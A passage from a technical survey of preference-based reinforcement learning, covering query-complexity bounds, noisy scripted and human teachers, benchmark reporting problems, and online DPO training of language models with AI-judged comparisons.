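| Stop asking about a state at a target accuracy | $\frac{H^3S^2A}{\epsilon^3}+\frac{S^4AH^3}{\epsilon}$ | $\frac{H^2SA}{\epsilon^2}$ | 394 million | 115,200 |
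| Keep asking until the steps run out | $\frac{H^2S^2A}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{S^4AH^3}{\epsilon}$ | $\frac{HS^2A}{\epsilon^2}$ | 285 million | 307,200 |

Querying until the steps run out uses every visit to a state and allows lower accuracy at states that are hard to reach. On the grid, this cuts the bound on steps by 28% at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 38-fold at $\epsilon = 0.01$, and raises the bound on queries 2.7-fold in both cases. The saving is small at $\epsilon = 0.1$ because the $1/\epsilon$ term, which both versions share, makes up most of the total. A $1/\epsilon^2$ term is the largest only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0007 on this grid.

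No algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than about $SA/\epsilon^2$ queries. The version that stops at a target accuracy is within a factor of $H^2$ of this limit.

### Are preferences harder to learn from than rewards?

A comparison contains less information than a pair of numeric rewards, so one might expect preference-based learning to need more interaction with the environment. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that it often doesn't. They place an interface called P2R between the teacher and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, P2R does the following:

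1. It considers all the reward functions that fit the answers so far, and checks how much they disagree about the difference in reward between $\tau$ and a fixed reference trajectory $\tau_0$.
2. If they nearly agree, it returns that difference as the reward, without a query.
3. Otherwise, it asks the teacher to compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times and converts the share of wins into a reward difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share of 73% means a difference of 1.
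4. It discards the reward functions that don't fit the new result.

The learning algorithm takes exactly as many environment steps as it would with numeric rewards, provided it tolerates small errors in them. The number of queries is at most of the order of

$$N_{\text{queries}} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{g(\epsilon)^2}\right)$$

Here $g(\epsilon)$ is the largest reward error at which the algorithm can still find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. The number $d$ measures the complexity of the possible reward functions, roughly as the number of times a learner can make a large prediction error before it identifies the right one. The factor $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. It is large when some comparisons are so one-sided that their outcomes hardly depend on the exact reward difference.

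The query bound does not depend on the number of environment steps, so a task with complicated physics and a simple goal may need many steps but few queries. Asking about every trajectory would make the number of queries grow with the number of steps. Learning the whole reward function before training the policy would require exploration at least as hard as reinforcement learning, unless good data already existed. P2R avoids this by using the exploration that the learning algorithm already does.

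The number of queries can still be very large. With $d=10$, $\kappa=5$, a permitted reward error of 0.2 and a 10% chance of failure, the formula for step 3 gives about 115,000 repetitions of a single comparison, ignoring constant factors. The repeated answers would also have to be independent, but a person who remembers the clips would probably repeat the first answer.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the teacher never makes mistakes. Of the two policies described earlier, one gambles on a reward of 1 and the other always earns 0.01. If the safe reward were 0.5, a perfect teacher would rank the episodes in the same order, but the safe policy would now be better. Occasional mistakes reveal the size of the difference because teachers make more of them on close comparisons. The same problem arises if nobody knows how reward differences affect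 the probability of a mistake. Xu and colleagues show that consistent answers are enough when every action has a predictable result, since the agent then has no gambles to weigh.

A teacher's preferences may not follow from any reward. For example, someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no single option is best. For such preferences, Wang and colleagues look for a random mixture of policies that wins at least half the time against any alternative. In this example, the mixture chooses each option a third of the time. Finding such a mixture is equivalent to solving a game between two learning agents, so these preferences call for a different kind of reinforcement learning.

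### Exploring first and asking later

In P2R, the teacher has to be available throughout training. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, move all the environment steps needed for the comparisons ahead of the first query. Their algorithm, REGIME, describes each trajectory by a list of known features $\phi(\tau)$ and assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of them. It proceeds as follows:

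1. Explore without a teacher and learn a model of the environment.
2. Use the model to choose $N$ pairs of policies whose feature differences cover as many directions as possible.
3. Run each pair in the real environment to obtain $N$ pairs of trajectories.
4. Ask the teacher about all of them, in any order or in parallel.
5. Fit the reward weights, and compute the best policy for them in the model.

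To choose the next pair in step 2, REGIME looks for the largest value of

$$\lVert x\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}, \qquad x = \hat\phi(\pi^0)-\hat\phi(\pi^1)$$

where $\hat\phi(\pi)$ is the average feature list that the model predicts for a policy, and $\Sigma$ adds up $xx^\top$ over the pairs chosen so far. Suppose the features are speed and posture, and $\Sigma$ has 100 on the diagonal for speed and 1 for posture. Two policies that differ by one unit of speed score 0.1, and two that differ by one unit of posture score 1, so REGIME picks the pair that differs in posture.

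The number of queries grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ and with the complexity of the reward, but not with the complexity of the environment. Because exploration doesn't depend on the reward, the same trajectories can be reused for people with different preferences.

Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents did badly when all the queries were made at the start, because the clips showed only beginners' play. REGIME avoids this problem by requiring a model that can predict what any policy would do, including an expert one. For episodes of 50 steps, the formula requires an average prediction error at least 100,000 times smaller than $\epsilon$, even if the features and weights have a length of only 1. Reaching that accuracy could take an enormous number of environment steps. Zhan and colleagues compare their framework to PEBBLE, but PEBBLE explores without a teacher for only 10,000 steps and then keeps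 querying the teacher as the policy improves.

Step 2 also has no known efficient algorithm. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues explain that maximizing the difference between two policies is computationally intractable, even in small environments with known dynamics.

### Asking only when uncertain

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, keep the teacher available but let the program skip questions. In every round, their algorithm runs its latest policy and the one from the previous round. It then draws two reward functions, with weights $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, from a normal distribution around its current estimate $\hat\theta$, and asks the teacher only if

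$$\mathbb E_{\theta_0,\theta_1\sim\mathcal N(\hat\theta,\,\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1})}\Big[\big|(\phi(\tau^0)-\phi(\tau^1))^\top(\theta_0-\theta_1)\big|\Big] > \eta$$

This is the average disagreement between plausible reward functions about how much better one trajectory is than the other. For a normal distribution, it equals about $1.13\,\sigma$ times the norm that REGIME tries to maximize, with $x$ computed from the two trajectories' features. REGIME has to search for a pair of policies with a large value, and that search is intractable. Wu and Sun's algorithm only has to check the pair of trajectories it has already collected.

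Disagreement sampling in PEBBLE uses a similar measure but always makes a fixed number of queries per session. A threshold lets the number of queries fall as the reward model improves. Comparing a clip from the latest policy with one from an older policy also keeps the two from being nearly identical, which can happen when both come from a single, almost deterministic policy.

The threshold $\eta$ determines both costs. With $d$ features, and a factor $\gamma$ for how hard the answers make it to learn the reward, Wu and Sun prove that

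$$\text{Regret}_T = \tilde O\big(\eta T\sqrt d + \sqrt T\,d^3H^{5/2}\gamma + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3\big), \qquad \text{Queries}_T = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^4\gamma^4}{\eta^2}\right)$$

A higher threshold saves queries but leaves errors that cost up to about $\eta\sqrt d$ per round. Setting $\eta = T^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and ½, and keeping only the dependence on $T$ gives

$$\text{Regret}_T = \tilde O(T^{1-\beta}), \qquad \text{Queries}_T = \tilde O(T^{2\beta})$$

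For a million rounds, these formulas give the following orders of magnitude:

| $\beta$ | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 3/8 | 5,600 | 31,600 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many queries, and no algorithm can avoid this trade-off in the worst case. Wu and Sun cite a proof by Sekhari and colleagues that any method with regret of order $T^{1-\beta}$ needs on the order of $T^{2\beta}$ queries in some environment. The powers of $d$ and $H$ may well be improvable.

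### Choosing a batch by experimental design

Wu and Sun's algorithm may still have to wait for an answer after any round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues group the questions into batches that several people can answer in parallel. (They write that neither Wu and Sun nor Wang and colleagues address the reduction of feedback, but both of those algorithms have a rule for skipping queries.)

The algorithm draws a reward function at random from around its current estimate, as in posterior sampling, and trains a policy for it with ordinary reinforcement learning. It collects pairs of trajectories from such policies without asking for preferences, and tracks the determinant of $V = \lambda I + \sum xx^\top$, where $x$ is the feature difference within a pair. The determinant grows when the pairs cover new directions. Once it has grown by a chosen factor, the algorithm selects questions from the batch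 by D-optimal design. It repeatedly picks the pair that raises the determinant most, and stops when the chosen questions raise it as much as asking about every pair once would.

Suppose a batch has ten pairs. Nine differ by one unit in how far a walker leans, and one differs by one unit in stride length. If $V$ starts as the identity matrix, asking about each pair once gives a determinant of

$$(1+9)(1+1) = 20$$

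The selection rule instead asks four questions about leaning and three about stride length, which gives

$$(1+4)(1+3) = 20$$

with seven answers instead of ten. The three questions about stride length use the same pair, so the calculation again relies on independent answers to repeated questions.

The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of $T$, and the regret bound is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$. The bound grows with the number of features as $d^{3/2}$, compared with $d^3$ in Wu and Sun's bound. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee fewer queries in the worst case, because the lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues still applies.

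The evidence for a saving in queries comes from the cart-and-pole task. With synthetic answers and ten runs per method, all versions of the algorithm were competitive with PPO trained on the true reward. The version with D-optimal design scored highest and used significantly fewer queries than the others. Even the version that queried every pair needed at most 150 answers, whereas PPO received 4.9 million numeric rewards.

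The method trained for 30 rounds of 30 PPO updates each, while the baseline used 50 updates in total. If every update used the same amount of data, preference learning took about 88 million environment steps, 18 times as many as the baseline. The whole run still finished in under three minutes in a fast simulator, but training on a physical cart would require a very different balance between steps and queries.

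### Why the bounds don't predict budgets for deep networks

The most favourable bounds assume a reward with known features or some other simple structure. A walker's reward might be a weighted sum of speed, height and effort, so the teacher's answers would only have to determine three weights. The reward networks in PEBBLE and its successors have to learn useful features from the same few answers. The theorems for linear rewards don't apply to these networks, and setting $d$ to their thousands of weights would give bounds too large to be useful.

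The Bradley-Terry model causes another problem. If each step earns between 0 and 1, two trajectories of $H$ steps can differ by up to $H$, and

$$\kappa = 2 + e^H + e^{-H}$$

$\kappa$ is about 5 for one step, 22,000 for ten and $5\times10^{21}$ for fifty, the length of PEBBLE's segments. The bound for P2R contains $\kappa^2$, so it is too large to be informative for clips of that length. Scaling the rewards so that a whole trajectory earns at most 1 would reduce $\kappa$ to 5. But the teacher would then prefer the best possible clip to the worst only 73% of the time, which is far too pessimistic when a walker strides in one clip and falls over in the other. Zhan and colleagues also study comparisons between single actions, where the number of queries depends on how much one action can change the outcome. This can be much less than the total reward of a trajectory.

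Several results also assume a reinforcement learning algorithm with performance guarantees. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume one that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward function, and Wang and colleagues assume one with a known limit on its steps. In practice, researchers use PPO or SAC, which have no such guarantees on a simulated humanoid. P2R is meant to add no environment steps to those the underlying algorithm takes, so the total has no guaranteed limit if that algorithm has none.

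Even when all its assumptions hold, a bound has to cover the hardest environment of its kind, and most environments are easier. Xu and colleagues tested PEPS on the 4-by-4 grid with at most 120 episodes, allowing at most 60 comparisons. When the answers were nearly free of noise, PEPS almost always found the exact best policy, although the formula had given 115,200 or 307,200 queries for a policy within 0.1 of the best.

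A bound may also measure something other than the quantity of interest. The bound for UBP2, Nabail and colleagues' planner, is stated in terms of episodes, not queries. Their sessions contained about four times as many queries on some tasks as on others, so the bound doesn't indicate how many answers a task needs.

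## Simulated teachers and human teachers

Measured query counts don't depend on these assumptions, but most of the counts come from a scripted teacher that never errs. Such a teacher can distinguish two strides that look identical to a person, and its 10,000th answer is as reliable as its first. The counts apply to human teachers only if people answer in much the same way.

### Teachers with known faults

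Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around scripted teachers that err in specified ways. Their teacher prefers the first of two $H$-step clips with probability

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\big)}$$

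where $r$ is the true reward. At $\beta=0$ the answers are pure guesses, and as $\beta$ grows the teacher always picks the larger total. A $\gamma$ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted by shrinking the weight of early steps. The program then reverses the answer with probability $\epsilon$. Before any of this, the teacher can skip the pair or call a tie. The benchmark has six teachers, each with at most one fault:

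| Teacher | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta\to\infty$, $\gamma=1$, $\epsilon=0$ | Always picks the larger total |
| Stoc | $\beta=1$ | Answers at random, mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | $\epsilon=0.1$ | Reverses 10% of answers |
| Myopic | $\gamma=0.9$ | Judges mainly the end of the clip |
| Skip | Threshold on the better clip's total | Skips pairs in which both clips earn little |
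| Equal | Threshold on the difference | Calls a tie when the totals are close |

For the Myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight and the first half carries 7%. The thresholds for skipping and ties are 10% of the average reward of a clip from the current policy. For example, if the walker earns 600 points in a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step clip earns 30, so the teacher calls a tie when two totals are within 3 points.

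Stoc and Mistake make different kinds of errors. Stoc picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the two clips earn 31 and 30 points, but less than 1% of the time when they earn 35 and 30. Mistake is wrong 10% of the time on both pairs. Stoc's errors seem more like a person's, but their number depends on the scale of the reward. If a task's rewards were ten times as large, the first pair would differ by 10 points and Stoc would almost never get it wrong. Lee and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for scale but kept $\beta$ at 1 on every task.

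A simulated teacher with only one type of fault may not behave like a real person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses these teacher models, adapting them to labels on single clips.

### A thousand answers, a hundred of them wrong

With a budget of 1,000 queries, the Mistake teacher gives about 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones (usually between 80 and 120). Suppose 200 of the queries compare a stride with a fall. About 180 answers favour the stride and 20 favour the fall. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the reward model predicts a 90% preference for the stride, which is a gap between the totals of

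$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2$$

At that gap, the 180 right answers push the totals apart with a combined slope of $180\times0.1=18$, and the 20 wrong answers push them together with an equal slope of $20\times0.9=18$. The model still ranks the stride above the fall, so the errors do little harm here.

Wrong answers matter more for behaviour that few queries cover. If only one answer compares a long stride with a short one, the model has a 10% chance of learning the ranking backwards, and no other answer corrects it. A large network can also fit wrong answers individually. An answer with a 10% error rate carries at most 0.53 bits of information, so 1,000 such answers are worth at most 531 perfect ones. A method that saves queries relies more heavily on each remaining answer, which makes it more vulnerable to errors.

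### How the two baselines fared

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO on two locomotion and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE did better in most environments, and by a wide margin on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. The paper reports these scores only in charts.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports PEBBLE's scores with five of the six teachers. The locomotion scores are returns, with a maximum of about 1,000, and the others are success rates. Each score is the average of five runs.

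| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
| Mistake (10%) | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |

The experiments in the Mistake row used 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 answers, from left to right, and those in the other rows presumably did too. Making 10 per cent of the answers wrong cut the Quadruped score by more than half but barely affected Button Press, which had a larger budget.

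PEBBLE also did better with a teacher that skips pairs or declares ties than with one that always picks a winner. The differences are small compared with the spread between runs, but Lee and colleagues found the same on Quadruped. Ties and skips keep forced choices between equally good clips out of the reward model's training data, so figures from an error-free simulated teacher can be too pessimistic for a person who is free to say "equal" or "can't tell".

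### Filtering and correcting answers

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they fit individual errors. Cheng and colleagues use this in RIME, which adds a filter to PEBBLE. If the reward model gives the teacher's answer a probability $\hat P$, its loss on that answer is $-\ln\hat P$. Suppose every correct answer has a loss of at most $\rho$. The model then gives correct answers a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so for a wrong answer

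$$-\ln \hat P \;\ge\; -\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \;\approx\; -\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

With $\rho=0.2$, correct answers have losses up to 0.2 and wrong ones start at 1.7, so a cutoff between them would separate the two perfectly. In practice the ranges overlap. RIME therefore adds a margin for uncertainty that shrinks during training, and sorts all the answers again at every session:

1. It trains on answers whose loss is below the cutoff.
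2. It reverses answers to which the model gives a probability below 0.1%, and trains on them too.
3. It leaves out the rest until the next sorting.

The cutoff ended at 0.97 on the walker and 0.71 on Button Press, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%. Late in training, the model therefore learned almost only from answers it already predicted. This is dangerous when the model is confidently wrong. For example, if a walker's reward model overrates standing still and scores it 6 points above a crouching stride, RIME discards a correct answer that favours the stride. If the gap is 7 points, RIME reverses the answer and trains on the error.

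To make early mistakes of this kind less likely, RIME first trains the reward model on the exploration rewards, so that it doesn't start from random weights. On the walker with 30% wrong answers, this step alone raised PEBBLE's score from 431 to 483 and the filter alone raised it to 457, but the two together raised it to 741.

#### The price in answers

The next table compares several remedies, each added to PEBBLE, with 30% of the answers wrong. The budget was 1,000 answers on the walker and 20,000 on Button Press.

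| Remedy | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 22% |
| Softened labels | 425 | 28% |
| Dropping the answers with the largest loss | 572 | 74% |
| RIME | 741 | 80% |

Softened labels, which STAR uses to limit the reward model's confidence, did almost nothing against wrong answers, and Lee and colleagues also found only marginal gains from them. Simply dropping the worst-fitting answers worked much better, and RIME's lead over this simpler method is within the spread between runs. The simpler method drops up to 30% of the answers in each training pass, or 300 of 1,000. That limit happens to equal the true error rate, which nobody would know in advance with human teachers.

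Cheng and colleagues don't report how many answers RIME discards, but they show how many more it needs as the error rate rises. They doubled the budgets when at least 20% of the answers were wrong, and at 30% they quadrupled Hammer's to 80,000. With 500 answers on the walker, RIME scored 909 at a 10% error rate and 493 at 30%. Doubling the budget at 30% raised the score to 741, about what plain PEBBLE achieved with 500 answers at 10%. Extra answers barely help above a certain error rate. With 45% wrong, going from 1,000 to 10,000 answers raised the score only from 164 to 313.

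The ranking of the query-saving methods also changed in the same experiments. On the walker, averaged over five error rates up to 30%, PEBBLE scored 692, RUNE 584, Meta-Reward-Net 537 and SURF 211. SURF was probably affected most because its pseudo-labels copy whatever the reward model has learned from wrong answers. RIME averaged 838 on the walker but did no better than PEBBLE on the cheetah task.

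All these errors were random. A person who consistently misjudges crouching strides teaches the reward model the same misjudgement, so the filter would keep the wrong answers and might throw out the right ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests RIME on this harder problem, using errors that depend on the features of the clips, at rates of 10 to 40%.

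### What people actually answer

Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students with no background in robotics and told them only that a one-legged hopper should learn backflips. Each student gave 100 answers per method, without knowing which method had produced a clip. The hopper trained with RIME learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of the students' answers contradicted those of a scripted teacher that used an expert's reward function.

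If those contradictions were random errors, each answer would carry about 0.03 bits, and 100 answers about 3 bits, which seems far too little to specify a backflip. More likely, the students agreed with the reward function on clear pairs and disagreed with it on close ones, or cared about something it leaves out. The expert's reward function had produced a less elegant backflip than human feedback had, so some of the contradictory answers may have been better judgements.

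*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports even more disagreement in two offline datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, where human answers contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of cases. The paper treats this as noise. But random guessing would contradict the true reward in about 50% of cases, so unless the excess is due to chance, the people must have judged by a different standard. Filtering can't fix that, and a low score on the true reward doesn't prove that the agent failed to learn what the people wanted.

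In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true return displayed above it, as a reference for ambiguous pairs. According to the paper, most of them still preferred the lower-scoring clip in some comparisons, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. The paper gives no count, and the displayed returns make the evidence hard to use because they probably made answers on close pairs more like those of a scripted teacher.

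Other studies with people measured different things:

- Eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* rated single trajectories on two simple tasks. Agents trained on simulated ratings did slightly better, though people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns.
- In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants each answered six queries per task about a robot's movements on a tabletop and its routes outdoors. They found the queries that CRED generated easier to judge than those of the other methods. The study compared the learned rewards with the true ones but trained no policy to a benchmark score.
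- *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) had participants label 50 pairs each and tried to train them to answer as a formula assumes. Training people to compare total rewards, as the Bradley-Terry formula does, led to comparatively poor results. Training them to judge how far each clip fell short of the best possible behaviour produced near-optimal policies more often than a control group's answers did.

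None of these newer studies estimates how many human answers replace 1,000 scripted ones. The best available estimate is still from 2017, when human answers were at least half as efficient as scripted ones on the robot tasks, based on single runs. For a first budget, it seems reasonable to double the scripted query count, and to expect to need more if the method has never been tested with a teacher that makes mistakes.

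### Why published figures disagree

Even with error-free teachers, results for the same method can differ widely between papers. In the QPA paper, QPA beat PEBBLE on Door Unlock, with 80% success after 2,000 queries. In tests by Ni and colleagues, which allowed at most 1,000 queries, QPA reached 28% and PEBBLE 52%. SURF averages 0.55 against PEBBLE's 0.46 in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, but does worse than PEBBLE in tests by Bai and colleagues.

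Query budgets explain part of this, since a method designed for few queries may lose its advantage when it has many. Clip length also matters. B-Pref uses 25-step clips for the robot arm, while many later studies use 50-step clips, so the teacher can watch either 50,000 or 100,000 steps over 1,000 pairwise queries.

Scores with the same name can also measure different things. In B-Pref, "normalized return" is an agent's return at the end of training divided by that of an agent trained with the true reward. The REED study uses the same name for this ratio averaged over the whole of training. By the REED measure, PEBBLE scores 0.66 on Button Press with 10,000 error-free answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues report 100% success on the same task. Both results can be right, because an average over training, which is also used for UBP2, includes the early failures.

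The number of runs limits the precision of all these figures. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 40 points, as they often do on the robot arm, the standard error is 18 points for an average of five runs and 13 points for an average of ten. B-Pref reports the mean of the middle half of its runs, which reduces the influence of a single failure but also hides how often runs fail.

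Headline results also need to be checked against a paper's tables. According to the REED abstract, the method reaches 83% of the true-reward performance on Quadruped with 50 labels. In the paper's table, the two versions of REED reach 65% and 31%, and the 83% figure is listed for Meta-Reward-Net.

### What a fair report would contain

A useful report would give performance at several query budgets and several numbers of environment steps. Testing three query budgets with ten runs each would take only 30 training runs, since regular evaluation during each run supplies the scores at every number of steps. Repeating the middle budget with a teacher that errs 10% of the time would show whether the savings persist despite these errors.

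Studies with human teachers should report the minutes spent, including waiting, as well as the number of queries. The students in the backflip test spent about 5 minutes labelling, but the session took 20 because they had to wait for the agent to train. If teachers are paid by the hour, their answers cost four times what the labelling time suggests. Showing some pairs to two people, or to the same person twice, would also help. If two people agree with each other and both contradict the scripted teacher, the true reward is the wrong standard to measure against.

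The total should also include prior data (steps taken before the first query, recorded datasets, demonstrations and answers about earlier tasks) and the runs used for tuning. Ni and colleagues tried three decay rates for their exploration bonus and reported the best results. This is common practice, and it takes no human effort when a program answers the queries. A person teaching a new task with 1,000 queries would have to answer about 3,000 to compare the same three rates.

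## Online preference learning in language models

Language models can learn from comparisons through the same loop as a walker or a robot arm, but steps and queries require very different amounts of resources. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The prompt is the starting state, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the finished answer is the trajectory. In a query, a person or another language model compares two answers to the same prompt.

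### What steps and queries cost here

For a language model, interacting with the environment means generating text. The transition dynamics don't have to be learned, because the next state is always the previous text plus one token. Thousands of answers can be generated in parallel, and the same prompt can be reused any number of times, so environment steps mostly just take compute. This changes if the model holds a long conversation or operates other software, since each step may then involve a user or an outside system.

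Expert comparisons remain expensive. If an expert takes a minute to compare two long answers, 200,000 comparisons take about 3,300 hours and cost about $333,000 at $100 an hour.

Before preference training, developers usually train a language model to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The model's first answers are therefore readable, and the first queries about them are informative, unlike the first queries about an untrained walker. A separate exploration phase like PEBBLE's adds little in this setting.

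The teacher also usually judges a whole answer at once. Many methods therefore treat the answer as a single action and each prompt as a separate problem, a setup theorists call a contextual dueling bandit. These methods need no critic to estimate the value of the next state, so they avoid the errors that critics cause in control tasks. But a verdict on a 300-token answer gives even less information about which part was good than a verdict on a 50-step clip.

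### Training without a reward model

In the standard pipeline, which Li and Yan summarize, developers fine-tune a language model, fit a reward model to a set of comparisons, and then train the language model on the predicted rewards. The language model generates new answers in the last stage, but the teacher never sees them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the reward model. It starts from the usual goal of earning a high reward $r$ without moving too far from the fine-tuned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

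$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[r(\tau) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $\tau$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. The best policy $\pi^*$ for this goal satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = r(\tau) - V$$

where $V$ depends only on the prompt. The language model's own probabilities can therefore serve as a reward model, with an implied reward of

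$$\hat r_\pi(\tau) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi(\tau) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\big)$$

In a comparison of two answers to one prompt, $V$ cancels, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(\tau^+,\tau^-)} \log\,\text{sigmoid}\big(\hat r_\pi(\tau^+) - \hat r_\pi(\tau^-)\big)$$

where $\tau^+$ is the preferred answer, $\tau^-$ is the other one, and $\text{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

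Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made the preferred answer $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as before and the other answer 1/148 as likely. The difference in the brackets is $0.1\times(5+5) = 1$, so the model predicts the teacher's choice with a probability of 0.73. The change per token is small, since a 100-token answer becomes 148 times as likely if each token becomes about 5% more likely.

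DPO needs less compute and is easier to implement than the full RLHF pipeline, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In its basic form, DPO is an offline method because it trains on a fixed set of comparisons, often between answers from other models.

### The online loop

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, turned DPO into an online method:

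1. The current model writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A larger language model judges which is better. It sees the pair in both orders, and the program averages the scores, because such judges can favour an answer for its position.
3. The program updates the model with the DPO loss and continues with new prompts.

The model in training was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and a large version was the judge. Human raters then compared the online model with one trained with DPO on existing human preferences.

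| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing posts | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpful answers | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmless answers | 60% | 36% | 4% |

An automatic judge also evaluated the models during training on the summarizing task. The offline model's win rate fell sharply after about 3,500 updates, while the online model's kept rising.

The result is impressive, but the two models differed in more than the age of the answers. The online model learned from a strong AI judge instead of people, and it received far more labels. A run of 12,000 updates with 128 pairs each uses about 1.5 million comparisons, which would take a person 25,600 hours at one minute per comparison. The source of the labels alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because in a four-way comparison on summaries, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time and a model trained by ordinary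 reinforcement learning from AI feedback only 3% of the time.

### The same labels, used online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. An 11-billion-parameter model labelled four existing datasets in place of human raters. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter language model directly on those labels. The online method first used the same labels to train a preference model of the same size, which then judged new answers from the language model. Both methods used IPO, a loss related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening it without limit.

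Tang and colleagues compared the models at equal KL divergence from their starting point. Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. They gave the offline method an advantage by pooling its results over many settings, while the online method used one fixed setting. The gap was larger on the summarization and helpfulness datasets than on the other two.

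The online method needed no additional labels from the 11-billion-parameter model. Instead, the preference model labelled about 128,000 fresh pairs, 32 in each of 4,000 updates. In this experiment, extra computation produced a better model from the same expert labels.

#### Explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
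| Online data cover more kinds of answers | Train offline on the online run's data in random order | Little improvement overall, though chat data were a likely exception |
| The offline answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the final online model | Win rate stayed low |
| Offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare accuracy with win rate | Little correlation |
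| The loss pushes pairs of answers apart | Imitate only the better answer of each pair | Gap remained, except on chat data |
| The models are too small | Train models with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap shrank slowly |

The first test shows that the order of the data matters. Offline training in the original order would have repeated the online run exactly. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling reduced performance significantly. A model evidently learns most from answers close to those it currently writes, much as QPA's agents learned more from queries about recent behaviour. The second test is consistent with this, because excellent answers from a much later model are far from what the starting model would write. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model.

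The third, more surprising result is that online models wrote better answers even though they ranked fewer than half of the pairs in the dataset correctly, while offline models ranked 60 to 70% correctly. The DPO loss helps explain this because it depends only on the gap between the two answers. In the earlier example, the gap would be the same if the preferred answer became 148 times less likely and the other one 3.3 million times less likely. The model would rank the pair correctly, but the lost probability would go to answers that nobody had judged. Tang and colleagues used IPO, which allows the same thing, and saw the preferred answers in the dataset become less likely in all their experiments, most of all in offline training. In online training, a bad answer that gains probability soon appears in a new pair, and the judge can mark it down.

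### Looking beyond likely answers

An online model that only samples its own answers may never generate a very good answer to which it assigns a low probability. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) calls this passive exploration, because new answers come only from the policy's randomness.

Xie and colleagues prove that passive exploration can fail even when there are only two possible answers. If the starting model gives the better one too little probability, online DPO can remain clearly short of the best policy for at least

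$$\frac12\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

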